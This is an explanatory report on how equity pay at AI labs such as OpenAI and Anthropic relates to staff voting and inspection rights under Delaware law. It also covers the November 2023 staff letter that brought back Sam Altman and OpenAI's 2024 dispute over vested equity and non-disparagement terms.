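# Employee equity at AI labs and whether it gives staff a formal say in company decisions

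## What an equity grant gives an employee and what it leaves out

Equity compensation is pay in the form of company shares, or of rights whose value depends on the company's. Start-ups use it to hire and keep people they could not afford to pay in cash alone. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, it can make employees rich, and it has given them a large share of the business. Using public information, jeanne-s (2026) estimates that staff own about 25% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while Microsoft owns 27% and OpenAI's parent, a charitable foundation, owns 26%. Does owning part of an AI lab through their pay give employees any say in its decisions?

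Equity gives most employees very little formal say in company decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a 2024 essay on how AI companies could share power, describes the usual bargain as a windfall if the start-up succeeds and, often, no formal way for staff to influence its decisions. An ordinary grant starts as a promise of money, and a vote comes late, if at all. Some companies have deliberately given employees voting stock. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, created a class of employee stock in 2026 that votes on certain limited matters, and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its staff shares with ten votes each.

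### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price, called the exercise price, that is fixed on the day of the grant. In UpCounsel's template *Stock Option Agreement for Equity Incentive Plan*, the employee signs a notice that lists the number of shares, the exercise price, and the dates when vesting starts and the option expires. In *Summary of Key Provisions* (2019), from the law firm Orrick's library of start-up forms, the exercise price of an "incentive" option (a type with tax advantages, open only to employees) is the full market value of the share at the grant, so the option has no built-in gain on its first day. The holder makes money by paying the exercise price and then selling the share for more, but may be unable to sell shares in a private company for years.

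A stock option carries no vote. The holder gets a vote only after exercising the option and being issued the share, which can take months. *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), a ruling by a magistrate of Delaware's business court, describes one such delay. Keesling, a consultant to a healthcare company, asked to exercise 5,000 vested options in April 2025. The board approved issuing the shares on September 30, and the magistrate treated him as a stockholder from that day. Two formal demands he had sent in the spring failed, in part because he owned no stock when he made them.

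A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. The holder pays nothing for the share, can vote it once it is delivered, and gets money by selling it. Private companies commonly set two conditions, a period of service and a stock market listing or sale of the company, so an employee who has worked four years for a grant may still own no shares and have no vote. With restricted stock, by contrast, the employee gets real shares at once, usually with voting rights, but the company can take them back if the employee leaves early. The *2022 Equity Incentive Plan* (2022) of HeartBeam, a small listed company, covers all of these instruments. Its stated purposes are to attract and retain personnel, give them an additional incentive and promote the success of the business, and they do not include sharing control.

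Until its reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units, which were claims on a share of the profits of its for-profit arm. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity* compared them to the "profits interest" that some private companies use, where a holder often shares in the proceeds of a sale only after profits pass a set threshold. Holders could receive money in two ways. OpenAI could distribute profits, of which it had none, or arrange for investors to buy units from staff.

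OpenAI's profit participation units gave employees no vote at any stage. VestedGrant's *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)* states this directly, but it is an unsigned tax guide and therefore weak evidence. The company's structure is better evidence. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explained that investors and employees did not own traditional equity stakes. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a nonprofit board still controlled the for-profit in September 2025 through a company that the nonprofit wholly owned, while the employees' interest was in a holding company. So even if the units had carried votes, employees would have had no election of directors to vote in.

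### Vesting, exit and the limits on selling

Vesting is the process of earning a grant by staying at the company. A common schedule runs for four years, with nothing vesting until the first anniversary and a portion vesting every month or quarter after that. Anyone who leaves early keeps what has vested and forfeits the rest. Vested options can also lapse, because many plans give departing employees only about three months to exercise them, and doing so can mean paying a large sum for shares that have no market. A contract can put even vested equity at risk. In 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of units that had already vested.

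Employees generally can't turn the shares they have earned into money until an exit, which is chiefly a stock market listing or a sale of the company. When Anthropic first filed to go public, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that a listing could let some employees sell equity they had earned. Some private companies hold tender offers before an exit, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

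Outside such events, the employee usually cannot sell without the company's permission, and a listing does not lift every restriction at once. The *Standard Stock Option Grant Package*, a set of grant papers from a real company, includes a lock-up, a period after the listing during which the employee has agreed not to sell. To enforce it, the company may issue stop-transfer instructions, which block any change of ownership in its share records. Anyone who acquires the shares is bound by the same lock-up, and the company keeps any right it has to buy the shares back during that period.

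Restrictions on selling stock affect employees' ability to protest as well as their wealth. Investors who dislike a listed company's conduct can sell their shares the same day, and if enough do, the price falls and the directors notice. Employees of a private lab cannot protest this way. If their stock also has no vote, they can influence the company only informally, by arguing, speaking out or quitting.

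### Owning without voting

An ordinary share carries economic rights, which are the holder's claim on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale, and voting rights, which are the power to vote on matters put to shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* each share has one vote unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. That certificate, usually called the charter, is the company's founding document, and it can create several share classes with different economic and voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, provides for one class with full economic rights and no votes beyond those the law requires, and for others with votes but no economic rights.

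Unequal voting rights have become more common among newly listed companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that listed that year, the figure was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. An employee who knows only what fraction of the company a grant represents therefore can't tell what share of the votes it carries.

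### What shareholders decide and what the board decides

For an employee who owns voting stock, the most important vote is for the board of directors. Stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them with or without cause.

Whether a minority such as the staff can elect a director depends on how votes are counted. By default the candidates with the most votes win, so a bloc with 25% of the votes elects nobody if the other 75% vote together. A charter may instead adopt cumulative voting, which gives each share as many votes as there are seats to fill and lets a holder put them all on one candidate. To be sure of one seat out of *n*, a bloc then needs just over 1/(*n* + 1) of the shares. For four seats that is just over 20%, so a 25% staff bloc could elect a director.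 Staff shareholders at OpenAI could not do so under either rule, because the OpenAI Foundation alone holds the special rights to appoint every director of the operating company, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

Stockholders also vote on changes to the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the directors must first adopt a resolution proposing the amendment, which then generally needs approval from a majority of the outstanding voting stock. According to Open Casebook, a free law textbook, this means stockholders can reject an amendment but cannot propose one. Staff who wanted the charter to guarantee them a say over safety policy could not put that to a vote themselves, however many shares they held.

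Some large transactions also need stockholders' consent, including most mergers. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires it for a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets.

The board decides nearly everything else, either directly or through the executives it appoints. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's decisions. In a case about the investment bank Moelis, Delaware courts repeated the principle that "directors, rather than shareholders, manage the business and affairs of the corporation." A stockholder who disagrees with a decision can't easily challenge it in court. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflicting interest made with due care and in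 good faith, even if it turns out badly.

Shareholders don't vote on which products to launch, what tests a model must pass before launch, or whether to sign a contract with an army, so even a million voting shares give a person no extra formal say over a model's release. OpenAI has moved such decisions even further from its stockholders. Its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, as jeanne-s describes. The charter terms in the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) require the board to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

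A company can depart from these defaults. Delaware law allows the charter to change the rule that the board manages the company, and a separate provision of the Delaware Code lets a company make contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite that rule. A lab could arguably use these provisions to give its staff a veto over releases or a right to be consulted before them. The obstacle is that such an arrangement would limit the discretion of the people who would have to propose or sign it.

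OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty gives employees no vote.

### Terms that take away votes or information

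The simplest way to keep votes from staff is to pay them in non-voting stock. The law gives holders of such stock one narrow protection. They vote as a class on any charter amendment that would change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of their class for the worse, whatever the charter provides. In 2022 Fox Corporation and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, amended their charters to shield their officers from certain claims for damages. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) reports that the court rejected a challenge to these amendments, holding that an amendment of this kind needs no class vote. Holders of non-voting stock can therefore lose something valuable to stockholders in general without a vote, as long as the amendment does not change the particular rights of their class.

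A company can also issue voting shares but use a contract to give someone else the votes. A proxy authorizes someone to vote another person's shares. In Delaware it normally lapses after three years, but the stockholder can sign one for longer, and can make it irrevocable if it is "coupled with an interest", meaning that its holder has a sufficient legal interest in the stock or in the corporation generally. Stockholders can also sign an agreement that determines how they vote. An employer could make either document a condition of receiving shares. The employee would then own voting stock while someone else, such as the chief executive, cast the votes, though a court might still have to decide whether the chief executive's interest was sufficient to make the proxy irrevocable.

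Employees who hold only options or undelivered stock units also have no right to inspect company records, and for a dissenting employee this may be a greater loss than the lack of a vote. Any stockholder of a Delaware company may inspect certain books and records for a "proper purpose", one reasonably related to being a stockholder. These include the minutes of board meetings, the materials that directors received for their decisions, and three years of annual financial statements. For someone who suspects that a board approved a dangerous product without proper scrutiny, minutes and briefing papers are more useful than one vote among billions. Stockholders must make the demand under oath and describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. The company may insist on confidentiality and redact unrelated passages, and courts can order other kinds of records only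 in narrow circumstances.

Companies began to ask staff to sign away their inspection rights. A 2020 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, between the e-cigarette company JUUL Labs and a stockholder named Grove, shows how this worked. Grove had exercised options on 5,000 shares. He had electronically signed one standard form to accept the grant and another to exercise it, and both purported to waive his inspection rights. The court decided the case on another ground. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Enforces Forum Selection Clause in Charter for Inspection Demand* (2020), a lawyer's commentary, noted that the waiver's validity remained open and expressed doubt that a stockholder could waive the right at all. *Bargaining Inequality* (2021), a law article on private companies worth more than a billion dollars, described their employees as "regularly coerced" into such waivers through option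 agreements.

Mitchell partly answered this question in Keesling's case in 2026, holding that a stockholder can waive the right by private agreement if the text is clear and the person gives up the right knowingly and voluntarily. The clause in Keesling's option agreement was unambiguous and had its own heading, but it failed the second test because Keesling had no lawyer, nobody negotiated the clause or discussed its effect, and he was unsure what he owned when he signed. Mitchell contrasted this with an earlier case in which the state's supreme court enforced a different waiver against investors who had lawyers and bargaining power and received something valuable in return.

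A magistrate's ruling on one set of facts does not bind every lab, but the reasoning fits most engineers who click through a standard form in their first week. Mitchell explicitly distinguished professional accomplishment from investment experience. A senior researcher who hires a lawyer to negotiate a large package is in a weaker position, because the lawyer's presence is evidence that the researcher understood the terms. Even a right that survives in court may be too expensive to use. Before the case began, the company warned Keesling to expect litigation costs above $300,000 and offered him $200,000 for his whole stake if both sides dropped their claims.

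### A worked example

A hypothetical listed company is worth $100 billion and has 10 billion shares of a single class, each worth $10. An employee was granted one million restricted stock units, or 0.01% of the company, vesting evenly over four years. After two years, the employee has received half the shares and, ignoring tax, has kept them all.

| Quantity | Working | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
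| Value of the whole grant | 1,000,000 × $10 | $10 million |
| Weight of the vote today | 500,000 ÷ 10 billion | 0.005%, or 1 vote in 20,000 |
| Weight of the vote after four years | 1,000,000 ÷ 10 billion | 0.01%, or 1 vote in 10,000 |
| Cost of a decision that cuts the share price by 10% | 1,000,000 × $1 | $1 million |
| Loss from leaving now | 500,000 × $10 | $5 million |

An employee's vote has almost no influence on its own, and a second share class with more votes per share reduces it further. Suppose a company has 10 billion shares, and the founders own 2 billion of them with ten votes each. The founders then have 71% of the 28 billion votes, enough to win every ordinary vote. An employee with 500,000 shares goes from 1 in 20,000 votes to 1 in 56,000, though their economic stake stays the same.

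Each extra share adds $10 to the value of a holding, but extra votes change nothing until a bloc is large enough to win. Staff who together owned a quarter of the single-class company could block a charter amendment if holders of another quarter joined them. They would have to organise to do that, whereas a fall in the share price would affect each of them regardless.

The listing does give the employee one formal power, which is to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests in their care. Plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Before the listing, this employee would have needed allies with about $2 billion of stock between them; afterwards, the $5 million of delivered shares is enough. The chances of winning are poor. Directors who were informed and had no personal interest in the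 decision are not liable unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it, and jeanne-s quotes a finding that no stockholder is reported to have won a suit to protect a company's public benefit mission.

Whether equity sets staff against caution depends on what they expect to happen to the share price. Suppose a delay to a new model would cut the price by 10%, while a rushed release has a one in five chance of causing an accident that halves it. The expected loss is 10% either way, so a holder who cared only about money would be indifferent. The incentive to rush comes from harms that fall on people outside the company and so don't affect the share price. Options strengthen that incentive. If the employee held a million options with an exercise price of $8, a fall in the share price from $10 to $9 would reduce the value of exercising them from $2 million to $1 million.

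An employee who thinks a release is reckless stands to lose $1 million by arguing against it and winning, $5 million by resigning over it, and nothing in the short run by staying silent. The loss from resigning shrinks as the grant vests, to $2.5 million after three years and nothing after four, unless the company adds a new grant, as many do. But once any lock-up has ended, the employee can sell the $5 million in shares they already hold and live for years without a salary, which makes resigning much easier than it would be for a recent hire.

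## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later it took him back, after nearly every employee had signed a letter threatening to quit. Staff had no vote on either decision. Their leverage was informal, based on their ability to leave rather than on any written right. Accounts still differ on whether money, loyalty or fear for the company motivated them.

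### Five days in November

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a business, and the charity's board had six members. Two, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ran the business. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Thursday, November 16, these four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

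The directors announced the decision on Friday and said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company within hours and three senior researchers followed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (2023).

Much of the detail came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, had brought over OpenAI's turn towards profit. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). Sutskever had sent the other three directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and Murati had supplied much of the material. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported Toner's testimony that the cause of Altman's removal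 was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single act. Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

In a meeting over the weekend, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves, resign or watch the executive team quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account. None of these things happened. On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision, and they replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI subsidiary.

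The staff letter began circulating on Monday, November 20. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* initially counted nearly 500 names. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that every current director resign. For the new seats, they suggested Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. If the board refused their demands, they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

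Altman returned as chief executive late on Tuesday. Taylor (2023) announced the following week that he now chaired the board, which also included D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The staff had won most of what they asked for, but D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained one at first.

Microsoft helped choose the replacement directors. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and colleagues had discussed 14 candidates. They vetoed at least two, and one of the others later joined the board, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Of the two people the staff had suggested, only Taylor joined the new board.

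### A board without voters

OpenAI's charity had no shareholders who could vote its directors out, and employees' profit participation units gave them no vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a charity's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and that typically only the directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

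The letter therefore had no legal force. Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, signed it on Monday, but the three who did not sign were a majority and could lawfully have ignored it. Investors had little more legal power over the board. Mathews (2023) reported that some were considering legal action, but a 2024 TIME article on the governance of AI labs pointed out that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

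Because the board did not answer to investors, it was also hard to pressure with a fall in the company's value. The staff complained in their letter that directors had told executives it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed. Sutskever confirmed in a 2025 deposition that Toner had said something to that effect, and recalled her wording as even more direct. When Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The Irish Times reported that the board was prepared to test whether staff would leave.

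### Why the threat worked anyway

The board would still have had a company to run if one researcher had resigned, even a famous one, but not if 97% of the staff had left. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, as writing that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern." The executives made it easier for everyone to act together. Murati's name came first on the letter, and hundreds of employees had already publicly posted hearts in support of Altman or the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

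Microsoft's job offer mattered just as much, because it meant the staff could expect to carry on the same work under the same boss. Otherwise they would have scattered among competing labs, and many might have hesitated. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. According to *Amoral Drift*, Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

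The offer also weakened the directors' best reason for holding out. If they worried that Altman could not be trusted with powerful AI, letting the staff leave would not have helped, because Altman would have been building the same technology at Microsoft, where the charity had no authority. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed, as an alternative, a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

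The company was also worth very little without its people. Murati testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Their response was reasonable because the software start-up's main assets were its researchers and its access to another company's computers.

It is much less clear whether the staff would have left. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, citing anonymous staff accounts, reported that Microsoft had promised only verbally to match everyone's pay, that one employee doubted it would make up for their lost equity, and that another said nobody wanted to work there. But the directors could not test the threat without risking the whole company.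 Courthouse News reported from the trial that Nadella, who had made the offer, was himself worried that employees would leave en masse.

### The share sale that was about to close

The crisis interrupted a tender offer. Fortune (2023) had reported in October that OpenAI was negotiating a sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the buyers. The previous sale had valued the company at $29 billion, so an employee's stake worth $1 million at the new price would have been worth only about $340,000 at the old one.

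The buyers planned to purchase up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Split among 770 employees, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. In a sale of that size, current staff would have received less on average, because former employees and other investors could also sell. Individual holdings must also have varied widely. Still, many of the employees who signed the letter were weeks away from the largest payment of their lives.

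The offer was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money when the board dismissed Altman. A different Fortune (2023) article called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. By Saturday night the deal looked safer because, according to The Information, staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

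If the sale had collapsed, staff would have lost the chance to sell their units for cash, with no other sale scheduled. If the company had collapsed too, the units would have been worth nothing. However, the buyers returned after Altman did, and OpenAI completed the sale by February 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported.

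### Why they signed

The timing makes money an obvious explanation, and some staff offered it themselves. One told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff stood to lose "millions and millions of dollars", as DailyAI reported. The remark is anonymous, and it is not known how many colleagues agreed. It does fit the threat to leave for Microsoft, which was odd because anyone who carried it out would probably have lost their equity. For someone who cared mainly about money, signing made sense only as a way to avoid having to leave.

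Sutskever is a counterexample, at least by his own account. He testified that he had not worried that weekend about losing his equity. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, which gives him some reason to remember it that way. But he had helped start the process that put the equity at risk, which he is unlikely to have done if he was trying to protect his shares.

Loyalty to Altman explains less of the support for the letter than the public messages suggested. Brown wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united, and many employees clearly did want their boss back. But while a signature showed that someone wanted Altman reinstated that week, it was poor evidence that they trusted him. The two people who had done most to supply the case against him were among the most prominent signers. One of them, Murati, stood by her criticisms of his management in her deposition and added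 that the problems persisted after he returned.

The board's silence badly damaged its position. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about the dismissal. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the reasons. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported McCauley's testimony that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had given staff almost no information to weigh against that claim.

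Toner partly blamed Murati, who she said "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her own complaints had influenced the decision. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told her colleagues on Friday what she had told the directors in private, some of them might well have declined to sign. But a fuller explanation would not have won over everyone, since Sutskever and Murati both signed despite knowing the reasons better than anyone outside the board.

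The evidence for peer pressure is thin. Wccftech reported that some employees felt pushed into signing, but it again relied on unnamed sources. Employees also had an incentive to follow their colleagues. Once several hundred had signed, refusing would not have protected anyone's job or equity, and it would have stood out if Altman came back. This may explain the last few hundred signatures better than the first few hundred.

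Signatories who explained themselves under oath gave another reason: they wanted the company to survive. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep it from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her account shows that an employee worried about safety could sign a letter against the directors most interested in safety.

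These motives are hard to separate because in November 2023 an employee who loved the work, one who admired Altman and one who wanted to buy a house all had reason to sign the same letter. Money probably explains why nearly everyone signed better than it explains why any particular person did, because it gave a reason to sign even to people who were indifferent to Altman or disliked him. The directors seem to have overlooked this. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

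### How much power scarce researchers have

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, includes Altman's return among its examples. It argues that the people who build AI systems hold more power than the chief executives because of supply and demand. Most technology companies could find thousands of people to fill a typical role, but an accomplished AI technologist once told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but training a replacement still takes years, and standout researchers earn $5 million a year or more. A lab's leaders have to listen to these researchers because losing them could destroy the lab.

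The essay concedes several limits on staff influence. Perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model they think too risky. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and company leaders control those budgets. Some researchers have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and others, often with similar ideas, will replace them. Staff have to organise before their scarcity gives them much influence, and according to the essay they have barely begun.

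The scarcity of top researchers also explains only part of what happened at OpenAI. The 747 signatories were nearly the whole company, and most of them cannot have been among the few people able to build a frontier model. Their signatures made the threat to leave look unanimous, though the danger to the company came from the rarest researchers.

The sources disagree more deeply about what staff would use their power for. The Brookings essay argues that staff have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the value of the stock, and may be more willing to make sacrifices for their values. *Amoral Drift* takes nearly the opposite view, and calls employees and suppliers with large profit stakes "superstakeholders". The chapter argues that OpenAI carefully shielded its board from investors, but then paid its staff and Microsoft in claims on future profits because it could not afford enough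 cash. As a result, it argues, the charity came under the pressure for profit it was meant to resist, from the people it most needed to keep.

The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what went on inside the company, and Campbell's testimony is a reason not to treat the whole staff as profit-seekers. But the chapter has the stronger argument about the direction of the pressure, because the staff used their leverage for the outcome that rescued the share sale. The events of November 2023 don't show what they would have done if caution had required them to give up the money.

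The Brookings essay suggests that staff press for an elected representative on the board, and that a discussion about firing a chief executive might then go differently. At OpenAI, such a director could at least have warned the other four before they voted how employees were likely to react. Without one, staff could make themselves heard only after the decision, and only by threatening to resign in numbers that could have wrecked the company.

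That method needs a sudden crisis, a demand simple enough for hundreds of people to sign within a day, and preferably somewhere else for them all to work. Most decisions about safety attract less attention. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety work, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company disbanded the team that he and Sutskever had led. Late that year OpenAI told Campbell that it was also dissolving her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. No share sale depended on that decision. About half the team, including Campbell, left the company, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

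## OpenAI's power over vested equity, 2024

Resigning gives employees leverage partly because they can then say why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its staff's vested equity to stop them from doing so. Piper (2024) broke the story in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by the news site Vox the week Leike resigned. Five days later, Vox published company documents under which OpenAI could cancel equity people had already earned, or prevent them from selling it.

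### What departing employees had to sign

The process began with a separation letter, in which OpenAI told departing employees with vested units to sign a general release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". An employee who signs a general release gives up the right to sue the company over what happened during the job. Employers often ask for one and usually offer severance pay in exchange, but OpenAI offered only the equity the employee had already earned.

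The agreement also barred signatories from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to a passage of Piper's article that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, adds that they became personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. The secrecy term helps explain why the arrangement lasted so long, because former employees who had signed could not warn the people still working there. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, dated the equity provision to 2019, and the forum post traces the agreements back to at least 2017.

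Although the separation letter allowed 60 days to sign, the papers expired after seven in two cases that Vox reviewed. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative wrote that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". The employees had a week to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk equity that could be worth millions of dollars to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and most people signed.

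The founding documents of Aestas, the company that managed staff equity, gave OpenAI the authority to cancel units. Anyone who left and did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested units. If OpenAI dismissed someone, it could reduce that person's vested holding to zero at its discretion. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described another clause that let the company buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Staff had been required to tell the tax authorities that each grant had a fair market value of $0, so some asked whether OpenAI could take their units for nothing. The company answered that it had never cancelled vested equity or required anyone to sell it back for $0.

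OpenAI could also shut people out of tender offers. When one employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and wrote instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept the units but had no practical way to turn them into money. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could carry out this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

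Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Restricting its resale is much more common. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases, and that OpenAI was far from the only one to take a tough approach.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's retreat

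Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. Time reported that about $2 million in equity was at stake. Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI and to tell people about the terms he had turned down.

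Altman responded the day after Piper's article appeared. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon himself had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Altman had signed the Aestas documents in April 2023. Gizmodo took the leak as a sign that Altman did know. The signatures don't prove this, because executives sign long documents without reading every clause. But even if Altman had not read these, he had approved a power to wipe out his employees' holdings.

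The threat of losing their units can persuade people to sign even if the company never cancels any. The fact that OpenAI never used the power is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, CNBC reported. The promise covered Kokotajlo. The company also said it would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported the release of only "a majority" of past employees.

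Some staff were not reassured. CNBC reported that an employee who resigned in early June wrote on an internal message channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken". He asked how Altman could expect people to trust him to develop powerful AI safely when he had failed at "the much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff. On June 4, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They argued that AI labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for a right to warn the public about dangers without reprisal.

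### Who could sell, and how much

Former employees who signed the exit papers still had less opportunity to sell their vested equity than current employees did. By June 2024 OpenAI had held three tender offers, including one that the November 2023 crisis interrupted. In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity each, while former employees could sell only $2 million, typically months later.

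OpenAI wrote in an internal document that it separated the groups to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, and to learn how much they wanted to sell before it committed to terms for former staff. These reasons explain why former staff had to wait better than they explain why their limit was five times lower.

People who had left for a competitor could not join a tender offer and had to sell privately to OpenAI or to investors it approved. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to give every buyer and seller in an offer the same information, which had in the past included details of unannounced deals with Microsoft. The concern is plausible, but the rule also penalised researchers for taking the jobs they were best qualified for. Two lawyers told CNBC that the rule might be open to challenge, when the Federal Trade Commission was about to ban most non-compete agreements. A federal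 court struck down that ban before it took effect, though California law already voids most such agreements.

OpenAI backed down on most of this within two weeks of CNBC's report. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a document in which the company promised current and former staff the same sales limit and let people who worked for competitors take part in sales on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the clause on forced buyouts at fair market value. If holders offered more shares than investors had agreed to buy, however, it would still cut back former employees' sales first.

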